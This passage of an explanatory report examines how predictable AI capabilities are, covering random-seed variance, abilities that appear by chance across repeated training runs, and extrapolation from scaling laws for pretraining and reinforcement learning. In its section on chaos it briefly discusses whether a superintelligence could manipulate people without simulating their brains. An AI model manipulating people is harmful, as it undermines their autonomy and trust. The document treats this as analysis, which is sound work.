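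These differences are tiny compared with other errors in forecasting loss. At Chinchilla's size, the losses predicted by the original and corrected Chinchilla laws differ by about 0.05, nearly twenty times the variation between the five OpenEuroLLM runs. Unless much larger models behave very differently, a better formula would improve a forecast more than knowing the random seed would.

Average test scores also vary little, though scores on individual tests vary more. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, but their scores on one grammar test spanned 1.6 points. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a training run with three different sets of text. The average score varied by only 0.2 points, while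 scores on a common-sense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. This experiment probably understates the variation between complete runs, because all three models shared the early period, when small changes matter most.

Jordan also found cases in which the seed made a real difference to quality. Jordan trained a larger and a smaller pretrained version of BERT to recognise paraphrases, 1,000 times each. The estimated standard deviation between runs was 2.1 points for the larger version and 0.2 for the smaller. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs varied much more when tested on sketches than on photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.26 points compared with 0.03. Forecasts are therefore probably less reliable for tasks that differ from the training data, and people often use AI systems for such tasks.

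In some chaotic systems, even the averages are unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe systems that can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, each with its own averages. Training would resemble such a system if some runs acquired a particular ability and others did not. This could happen even if the average loss varied little between runs.

### Does chaos limit what AI could do?

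Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos also limits how good AI systems themselves can become at some skills, because no intelligence can make predictions that depend on immeasurably small details. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with three games. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, so no AI could do much better. Chess left plenty of room for improvement, and computers overtook the best human players long ago. But no player, human or artificial, could plan a pinball shot that depends on a long series of bounces.

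If this argument is right, we can make some unusually firm forecasts. For example, no AI system will reliably predict the weather on a particular day several months ahead, however much computing power it has.

AI Impacts also applies the argument to people. Chaos in networks of neurons typically amplifies small differences in less than a second, so even an extremely accurate simulation of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. AI Impacts suggests that this would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people, but it accepts that some human behaviour is predictable and that statistical predictions may still work. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's article replied that many people are already good at manipulating others. They do this without simulating anyone's brain, so a superintelligence might not need to either.

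Other readers objected that intelligent agents do not have to predict everything that affects them, because they can choose plans that work whatever happens. People do this when they build houses to withstand any ordinary weather. Heninger's own example, pinball, supports this point. Professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic.

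An agent may be able to exploit chaos, since a small push can have a large effect on a sensitive system. But it would have to keep measuring the system and correcting course, because new errors would keep growing. AI Impacts gives the example of controlling the weather by seeding clouds, which would require daily adjustments. If the agent lost contact with the system, it would soon lose control. Opponents who could respond quickly might also cancel out its pushes.

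The argument from chaos therefore supports forecasts about what AI systems will be unable to predict, but it is much weaker evidence about what they will be unable to achieve. To rule out an achievement, a forecaster would have to show that every way of reaching it depends on an impossible prediction. That is probably true of few practical goals, since people already carry out long, complicated plans in a world full of chaotic systems.

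## Training the same model many times: when abilities appear by chance

A new random seed barely changes a network's pretraining loss, but it may still determine whether the network acquires a particular ability. To find out, researchers have to train the same model many times and test every copy. Zhao and colleagues did this with hundreds of copies of small models. For some abilities the results formed a bimodal distribution, with one cluster of models that had the ability and another cluster that lacked it.

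### Hundreds of runs on counting and addition

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on two tasks. In the counting task, a model is given two numbers and has to write out every whole number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers. Training covered counting sequences of up to 30 numbers and sums of up to 35 digits, while the tests used sequences of 60 numbers and sums of 40 digits. A model could pass only if it had learned a method that worked beyond the lengths used in training. The team trained 250 copies of each size of counting model and 200 of each size of addition model, changing only the seed.

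They then plotted accuracy against model size with one run at each size, as graphs of emergent capabilities usually do. For some seeds, accuracy rose steadily as the models got larger. For others it stayed low and then jumped, although the data and settings were the same. The same seed number produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different shapes, so each point on a graph is a separate random draw. A jump appears wherever one draw comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one.

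The chance of success changed much more gradually. On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average over all runs rose more smoothly, and so did the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right.

Models below a minimum size could not succeed. On addition, highly successful runs first appeared when models had at least three layers or, in a separate series, at least two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the components that select which earlier tokens to draw on.) On counting, every one-layer model failed the long test, however wide, despite being nearly perfect on the lengths it had trained on. A forecaster can be sure that a model below the minimum will fail, but can give only a probability of success for a model above it. The minimum was also well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one model per size would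 probably have overestimated it.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The addition models still fell into two groups. On counting, the failing group was more spread out but still visible. All-or-nothing scoring therefore did not create the clusters.

As the counting models got wider, their average accuracy fell and then rose. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but the chance of success dipped, which pulled the average down. A forecaster who extended the early decline would have predicted a further fall just before accuracy recovered.

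### A language model and a rule of grammar

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be extremely expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random values, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with practice questions for MMLU. They repeated this up to 80 times for each setting.

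When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to 0% on MMLU. At 10%, the copies split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. The larger model needed only a 10% share for all its copies to reach that level.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a model scores 0% only if it fails to give valid answers. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format. The split was still real, since it also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, but the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster.

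A third experiment tested whether models learn a rule of English grammar. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front. A model might instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 copies of each model and tested them on sentences where only the correct rule works.

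Most three-layer models scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. In this case, a single run's result was harder to predict for the larger model.

### Abilities that appear at random times

Baherwani and colleagues studied when abilities appear during ordinary pretraining. They used ten copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with versions saved throughout training. In one test, the model reads a string followed by the same string without its last token, and must predict that token. The researchers counted the ability as present once the model ranked the correct token as most likely.

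Some of the smaller copies never learned to do this. All ten copies with 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned it sooner on average, but copies of the same size learned it at very different points in training. A harder test required a model to work out that if Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over a drink, Mary receives it. Most copies with around 124 million parameters failed this test.

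To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last saved version of a model without the ability and the first version with it:

1. They ran the later version on the test and recorded how each attention head distributed its attention over the earlier tokens.
2. They ran the earlier version on the same text, but replaced one head's attention pattern with the recorded one.
3. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 whose replacement most increased the probability of the right answer.
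4. They replaced the patterns of those heads together.

The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could, although its parameters had not changed. Apparently, it had lacked only the right attention patterns. The copying test required at least two, one attending to the previous token and one to the matching place in the first string.

The tests used one example of each task, and when a model succeeded varied from one example to another. The models were also small and the skills basic. Still, the experiment shows that the randomness affects something specific inside the network.

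Random timing could also explain why some runs fail. Suppose a run has the same small chance of acquiring a skill at every step, so that the average wait is w steps. If training lasts T steps, the chance that the run acquires the skill is

P = 1 − exp(−T/w)

Raising this chance from 10% to 90% requires either training about 22 times longer or making the typical wait about 22 times shorter. A larger model that learns faster would therefore also learn more reliably, as the Pythia models did. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) may explain such waits. In its simplified networks, training gets stuck in a poor solution until the noise from using small batches of data happens to push it out. The typical wait grows exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate, so after a modest change in either setting, few runs might learn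 a skill that most runs learned before.

Other abilities appear at predictable points in training. Language models learn early on to complete a pair of tokens they have seen before, using attention heads called induction heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fitted a formula that uses the batch size and the length of text the model reads at once to predict how many training updates it takes for these heads to form. This is a reason not to assume that every skill appears at random, although the paper used only three seeds to check whether the timing varies between runs.

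### The best possible forecast of one run

Suppose researchers have measured how often models of four sizes acquire a skill. Someone who knows these probabilities exactly still has an irreducible forecast error of p(1 − p) for a single run:

| Model | Chance of acquiring the skill | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 0.09 |
| Second | 30% | 0.21 |
| Third | 60% | 0.24 |
| Largest | 90% | 0.09 |

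A run's outcome is hardest to predict in the middle of the transition, where even someone who knew the exact probability of success could predict it little better than by tossing a coin. Grammar tests on real models fit this pattern. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three copies of a language model on 34 grammatical phenomena and found that the seed made little difference to most of them. Two phenomena with larger differences had an average accuracy of about 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

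Developers usually train one model at each size. With the probabilities in the table, four such runs, one per size, would show a single clean jump in about 70% of cases. The jump would come at the second size in 15% of cases, at the third in 34% and at the largest in 23%. In about a quarter of cases, a larger model would lack a skill that a smaller one had. Someone who saw only one set of four results could not tell that the underlying chance had risen smoothly.

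In practice, a forecaster also has to estimate the probability. If the forecaster trains n trial copies of the third model and uses the share that succeeded as the forecast, the expected Brier score is 0.24 + 0.24/n. With ten copies this is 0.264, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The forecaster needs more than 24 copies to do better than 0.25. Training more copies is expensive but shrinks the 0.24/n term, while the initial 0.24 remains until somebody fixes the seed.

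The error also depends on the question. Forecasting whether any model will have an ability can be easier than forecasting whether a particular model will. If a developer makes three independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of producing the ability, at least one will succeed 94% of the time, and the best expected score falls to 0.06. If five companies each have an independent 30% chance, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them succeeds.

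### Why averages are easier to forecast

Now suppose a benchmark covers 100 skills, and a run has a 60% chance of acquiring each one. If the skills are independent, the run will acquire 60 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5. A forecast that the model will score 60% will usually be within a few points of the actual score, even though nobody can predict which skills it will acquire.

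This advantage depends on the good and bad luck cancelling out. If the same event in training helps or harms many skills at once, they are correlated. For n skills with a correlation of r between each pair, the standard deviation of the share acquired is

√(p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

| Correlation between skills | Standard deviation with 100 skills | With 10,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 points | 0.5 points |
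| 0.01 | 6.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.1 | 16.2 points | 15.5 points |
| 0.3 | 27.1 points | 26.8 points |
| 1 | 49.0 points | 49.0 points |

If the correlation between skills is 0.1, testing 100 of them reduces unpredictability only about as much as testing nine independent ones, and adding thousands more hardly helps. The benchmark is as unpredictable as a single skill if the correlation is 1.

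The correlation between skills in real models seems low in most runs, with occasional exceptions. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared fifty Pythia models, ten at each of the five sizes that Baherwani and colleagues used. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but copies often gave different answers to the same question, with agreement only about halfway between chance and a perfect match. However, two of the ten largest models had sudden spikes in their loss during training, which damaged several abilities together and left both models with below-average scores on a set of four tests.

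In those two runs, statistics of the parameters began to look abnormal long before the test scores fell. However, van der Wal and colleagues could predict the final scores reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

An average over several benchmarks can be harder to forecast than one of them. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used small models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. The error was 0.31% for HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and 1.03% for the average of all 30 benchmarks. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so its score is already an average over many right and wrong answers. Combining it with noisier tests can make the forecast worse.

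### Larger models and reinforcement learning

The main weakness of this evidence is that the models were small or only partly retrained, and nobody trains a frontier model many times. Repeated runs are rare even for much smaller models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that two recent comparisons of training methods, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, used one run per method. In one setting of its own experiments, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, one of three runs failed completely.

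In one of the largest studies of this kind, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the seed for the starting parameters. The standard deviation of the models' scores was below one point on most benchmarks, including 0.2 points on HellaSwag, but it was 2.2 points on a test with only 100 questions.

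This is reassuring for average scores, but the study provides little evidence about abilities that appear abruptly. The models were still at chance level on MMLU when training ended. They scored 37% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of asking for a letter, so they had some of the knowledge but could not yet use the multiple-choice format. A separate model with 13 billion parameters suddenly learned the format after about 800 billion tokens. Madaan and colleagues trained that model only once, so we can't tell how much the timing would vary between runs.

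Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters each and found that the benchmarks on which scores varied more between runs were also those on which a single run's score fluctuated more near the end of training. Developers can therefore estimate ordinary noise from one run, which takes less compute than training many. But one run cannot reveal a bimodal distribution, because its score falls in only one cluster.

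Post-training takes less compute to repeat than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) did this three times on programming problems. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 points for models with 32 billion. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a model with 35 billion parameters had success rates of 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8% on machine-learning tasks. Scores on individual tests can vary more. *PRIOR* (2026) ran training three times for a model that interprets images, and found a standard deviation of 1.1 points overall but 3.4 on one test of reading charts.

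Three runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. If all three succeed, the true chance of success could be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. Even for the larger Pythia models, which succeeded in ten runs out of ten, it could be as low as 74%.

Some studies of post-training have found that runs fall into clusters by performance. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) fine-tuned a model to operate a computer. On the hardest case, about 40% of runs succeeded around 9% of the time and the other 60% around 80% of the time. With only ten runs, the evidence for two clusters was suggestive (p = 0.07). The random seed explained at most a tenth of the variation, less than the choice of training examples. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) found a clearer division. With one method, six of eight runs learned to solve hard equations, while runs that stalled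 mostly solved the easiest type.

Reinforcement learning could make abrupt, random gains more common, because a model that never completes a task gets no reward to learn from. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of short and long problems, where the model masters the short ones first. If the next length is much harder, its reward there stays near zero for a long time, apart from a few lucky guesses, and then rises quickly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the same pattern in models with 4 and 14 billion parameters learning to write programs. When the rise happens could depend heavily on chance, though neither paper measures how much the timing varies between runs.

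For any one skill, randomness usually fades as models grow. Larger Pythia models learned to copy reliably. With 10% practice questions, every copy of the larger Qwen model learned the answer format, while only some copies of the smaller one did. But larger models can also learn harder skills, which may be just as random when they first appear. Experiments by Baherwani and colleagues on artificial tasks support this. Making the relevant text longer turned an easy task into one that their models could not learn in 10,000 steps. The randomness is therefore more likely to move to harder skills than to disappear, although no experiment has tested this at the frontier. This matters to forecasters because the skills they most want to predict are usually the newest ones.

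Developers may be able to make these skills more predictable. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that a model trained on questions needing one or three reasoning steps, but none needing two, may eventually learn the three-step questions, though unpredictably. In Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks, including enough examples of intermediate difficulty made advanced skills appear early and consistently. Knowing what the training data contain could therefore help a forecaster predict with some confidence a skill that may seem a matter of chance given only the model's size and the amount of data.

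## Predicting large models from small ones

Developers can train many small models cheaply and extend the trend to a frontier model, which nobody trains many times. Some first predict the large model's loss from its compute and then its benchmark score from the loss. Others fit a curve directly from compute to score. Both methods have produced accurate forecasts, mostly for tests on which small models already had some success.

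### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known example dates from 2023. While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI predicted its final loss and part of its programming ability, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes. For the loss, the company fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is compute, c is the irreducible loss, and b is negative. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results. It closely matched GPT-4's loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

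For programming, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of Python problems with automatic checks. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(average log pass rate) = α/C^k

where α and k are positive constants. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a similar formula from the scaling law for loss. The probability of writing a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the negative logarithm of that probability is the sum of the losses on those tokens. If each of these losses falls towards zero as the same power of model size, their sum does too.

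If the negative log pass rate halves with every tenfold increase in compute, a pass rate that starts at 1% rises to 10%, 32%, 56% and then 75%. This looks like a sudden new ability on an ordinary graph, but a forecaster who had measured the 1% and the 10% precisely could have calculated the rest.

Very low pass rates are hard to measure. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, testers need tens of thousands of attempts to estimate the rate. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The forecasts did not cover the 15 hardest problems, which were the most likely to require a new ability. OpenAI also kept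 GPT-4's size and compute secret, so outsiders could not repeat the fit.

### Predicting the score from the loss

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, published their method in full. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. They then made forecasts in two steps:

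1. They used the number of parameters and training tokens to predict a model's loss on the right answers to a test. The formula had the same form as the Chinchilla law, with new constants for each test.
2. They used this loss to predict accuracy, with an S-shaped curve that rises from the level of guessing towards 100%.

The targets were a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets combined. The larger target used about 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder.

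| Test | Questions | Error for 7B model (points) | Error for 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The errors averaged about 4 points but ranged from almost nothing on MMLU to 11 points on ARC-Challenge. On the two ARC tests, the first step overestimated the loss, so the second underestimated the accuracy. When Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on ordinary web text instead, the errors on ARC-Challenge fell to 0.9 and 2.5 points, but the errors on MMLU and HellaSwag rose. A forecaster choosing between the two kinds of loss before the large models existed would not have known which would work better for each test.

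Bhagia and colleagues suggest that fluctuations in a small model's loss near the end of training could help identify unreliable forecasts in advance. Across ten tests, the size of these fluctuations had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in predicting the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from its actual loss. However, the correlation falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande, a very noisy test that they had left out of their main eight.

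The ladder also works only if the small models do better than chance. Bhagia and colleagues scored each option by the probability the model gave to its full text. In the more common format, where the model sees all the options and answers with a letter, the small models scored no better than chance. The 7-billion-parameter model learned this format after about 70,000 training steps, when its scores on all the tests jumped together. The larger model learned it after about 20,000.

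To forecast MMLU scores in this format, the researchers had to use results from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's training and the first quarter of the larger model's. The forecasts were off by less than half a point, but such a forecast comes too late for a developer deciding whether to start the run.

### Predicting the score directly from compute

Researchers at Apple found that they could skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the formula

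−log Q = A/C^α

Here C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The constants A and α differ by benchmark. The curve has the same shape as OpenAI's. The team ran 130 experiments, testing models of up to 17 billion parameters on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

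Errors averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. In a separate comparison on the same data, the direct method had an average error of 1.5 points, while methods that first predicted the loss had errors of more than 4. Krajewski and colleagues explain that errors in the predicted loss grow when the second step converts it into accuracy. In an extreme example from Bhagia and colleagues, who tried a version of the loss that takes wrong answers into account, accuracy on PIQA rose from chance to 83% as this loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

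But Bhagia and colleagues had found a one-step formula less reliable than their two-step method. The one-step formula had seven constants, which they fitted to only 16 finished models. The Apple formula has two, and all the runs in the comparison used 20 tokens per parameter. The number of constants may therefore matter more than the number of steps. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a more flexible direct formula. On average it fit the known results better than the simple one, but its forecasts were slightly worse.

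The Apple forecasts extrapolated much less far than the ladder's. The researchers also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because those results were too noisy. They report that forecasts become reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by test. A developer whose small models are below that threshold has little to extrapolate from.

### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

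*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) seems to conflict with these results. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss for 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend at all.

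Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of success. Lourie et al. classified the shapes of existing trends and did not measure forecast error for larger models. They counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, whereas Bhagia et al. and Krajewski et al. used S-shaped curves and counted a forecast as good if it was close to the result.

The studies also used different tasks. OpenAI left out the hardest problems, Bhagia and colleagues left out two noisy tests, and the Apple team ignored results close to chance. These choices were reasonable, but they removed many of the cases that Lourie and colleagues would have called irregular. The successes therefore show that good forecasts are possible for well-measured tasks that small models can already partly do. They don't show how often a forecast would succeed for a task chosen at random, and neither does the 39% figure, because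 the 46 tasks were not a random sample of what people want AI to do.

Some irregular trends may also come from how the experiments were set up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that the trends for three of them differed clearly between the studies. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used more answer options. On BoolQ, one study found no trend because its models had very similar losses, while a trend was visible in the other, which covered a wider range of losses. More experiments could reduce this part of the error.

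### When the training data change

A scaling law that predicts well can fail when the training data changes. Ge, Xing and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory (*Capability Salience Vector*, 2025) trained two series of models on the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. With the same compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The Apple team trained models only on C4, a collection of web text. The models' programming and mathematics scores stayed near zero, although their general knowledge scores still followed the formula.

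Measuring the loss does not solve this problem, because the result depends on which text researchers use to measure it. In the 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, models trained on the C4 and RedPajama collections followed the same trend on HellaSwag when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, C4 seemed much better. On a test of conversational question answering, switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better.

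Loss predicts test scores much better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later study of very small models, found that models with equal loss had similar scores on several tests, even when their architectures differed. Developers can therefore use loss to compare two designs trained on the same text. Forecasters outside the company usually don't know the data mixture, so they may predict the wrong score even if they know exactly how much compute was used.

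Ge and colleagues proposed giving some tokens more weight than others when calculating the loss, so that it better reflects the skills a benchmark requires. They learned the weights from existing models' benchmark scores and reported mean squared errors of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 points. This could help a forecaster compare models trained on different data, but learning the weights requires benchmark scores from many models.

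### Scaling laws in models with a few million parameters

Small models are much cheaper to train, but many researchers had found them too erratic to support a scaling law. In the 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues argue that the cause is poor tuning of the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size. They tried many random combinations of these settings on models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used the best results to predict the loss of a model with 268 million.

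With only four configurations for each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the law still could not be estimated reliably, and with 64 it was clear but its forecasts were poor. The forecasts became accurate with 256 configurations. Further improvements to the method brought the typical error for the largest model below 0.005 bits per character of text.

Small models need so much tuning because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random configurations of the smallest model would all miss that range about 72% of the time. The search is still practical, because one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

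Long-range forecasts were unreliable even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, using separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves were close together near the data but spread widely at much larger scales, because estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly between samples. Small models' losses are so far above the irreducible loss that they provide little information about its value.

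Two simple curves show the effect. Let C be compute, measured so that the smallest run has C = 1:

L = 1.5 + 1.5/C^0.1

L = 1.7 + 1.3/C^0.124

The curves differ by at most about 0.015 between C = 1 and C = 1,000. The gap grows to about 0.06 at C = 1 million and 0.11 at C = 1 billion. A developer with noisy results from that first range could not tell which curve was right.

This uncertainty can affect practical decisions. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. Putting them before the main calculations in each layer worked better at every size they tested. The fitted curves predicted that the other design would eventually overtake it if each design had its own irreducible loss, but not if both had the same one. The team recommended the first design because it performed better at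 sizes near those tested and was easier to tune.

### How extrapolation multiplies error

Even if the trend really is a straight line, small errors in the measurements grow with distance. Suppose a developer trains models at four sizes, each using ten times as much compute as the last. On a logarithmic scale, the runs are at 0, 1, 2 and 3. If every measurement has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the fitted line at position u is

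σ × √(1/4 + (u − 1.5)²/5)

The number 1.5 is the average position of the four runs, and 5 is the sum of their squared distances from it.

| Position of forecast | Compute compared with the largest run | Standard error | If σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1× | 0.84σ | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 100× | 1.64σ | 3.3 points |
| 7 | 10,000× | 2.51σ | 5.0 points |

The forecast depends more on some runs than on others. At position 5, it is a weighted sum of the four measurements, with weights of −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3. If the score of the largest of the small models is one point too high, the forecast is 1.3 points too high. The same error in the second run lowers the forecast by only 0.1 points.

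This growth is fairly slow, since each further tenfold increase in compute adds less than half of σ. It would not prevent useful forecasts of a quantity as steady as pretraining loss. But the calculation assumes the straight line is correct. If it is not, the errors can be much larger, and more measurements at the same four sizes might not reveal them.

Lourie and colleagues used these weights to derive a rule for dividing a tuning budget among model sizes. They assume that the best of M random configurations falls short of the ideal loss by an amount proportional to 1/M^(2/γ), where γ is roughly the number of independent ways in which changing the settings affects the loss. As models grow, γ falls from about 2 to 1. A gap that takes 100 runs to reach when γ is 2 takes only about 14 when γ is 1, and nearly 900 when γ is 3. The best number of runs at each size is then

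M = (2hA/(γλN))^(γ/(γ + 2))

where h is the size of the weight, A measures how much results vary between configurations, and N is the cost of one run. The developer chooses λ so that the total cost equals the budget.

Suppose each size takes four times as much compute per run as the one below, and the developer wants to predict the next size up. From smallest size to largest, the weights, ignoring their signs, are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If A is the same at every size, the largest size should get about 20% fewer runs than the second-largest but about three times as much compute. The smallest size should get the most runs because each one takes so little compute. The second-smallest has a weight of zero, so one run is enough.

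Lourie and colleagues have not yet tested the rule experimentally. The rule also treats the scaling law as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is correct only if the developer already knows the irreducible loss. Better tuning therefore cannot remove the uncertainty that made their long-range forecasts disagree.

### Breaks beyond the observed range

Some trends change direction suddenly. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such trends with a formula that joins several power laws. With one break, it is

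y = a + (b/x^c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure of performance such as the error rate, and x is compute, data or model size. The break is at x = d, and c₁ is the change in slope there. The constant f controls how gradual the change is, with smaller values giving a sharper break.

This flexibility helps when the data already include a break. Of the five formulas the team compared, this one gave the best forecasts on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. But it needs some evidence of the break. In an experiment on adding four-digit numbers, the error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only by including results from models trained on at least 720 examples, well past the break. Each point was also an average over more than 1,000 training runs.

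Their formula shows why earlier results are of so little use. Suppose c₁ = 1 and the largest model so far is halfway to the break, at x = d/2. A gradual break, with f = 1, already makes the removable error (the part above a) a third lower than it would be without a break. With a sharp break, where f = 0.05, the error is lower by only about 5 parts in 100 million. If each run has 1% noise, a developer would need more than 40 billion runs to reduce the standard error to that size. Caballero and colleagues conclude that nobody can extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

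Similarly, OpenAI's smaller models did worse on a test called Hindsight Neglect as their size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who extrapolated from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

A follow-up paper, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), reports an accurate extrapolation for sparse parity, the puzzle on which networks show no visible progress at first. Each data point was an average of more than 100 runs. A developer who trains a large model only once has no other runs to average, and when that model learns a skill may depend on chance.

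The limit applies to forecasters who have only the earlier scores. Someone who understood the cause of a break might still foresee it, for example by testing the component skills of a complex task. More runs at the same small sizes are not a practical substitute for that knowledge.

### Reinforcement learning and computing at answer time

All these forecasts concern pretraining, which used to determine most of a model's test performance. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after post-training. Now that developers rely more on post-training, a forecaster could predict the pretrained model's performance accurately and still badly underestimate the finished model's.

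Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve, which has the form

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They left out roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time, which made the fit more stable. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve does not predict how well the model will do on other tasks.

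The ceiling is hard to estimate early for the same reason that irreducible loss is. Suppose two training methods both start from a pass rate of 20%, with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and C_mid = 1, and the other has a ceiling of 80% and C_mid = 1.6. Their pass rates differ by less than one point until C reaches 0.5. At C = 10, the pass rates are 56% and 72%.

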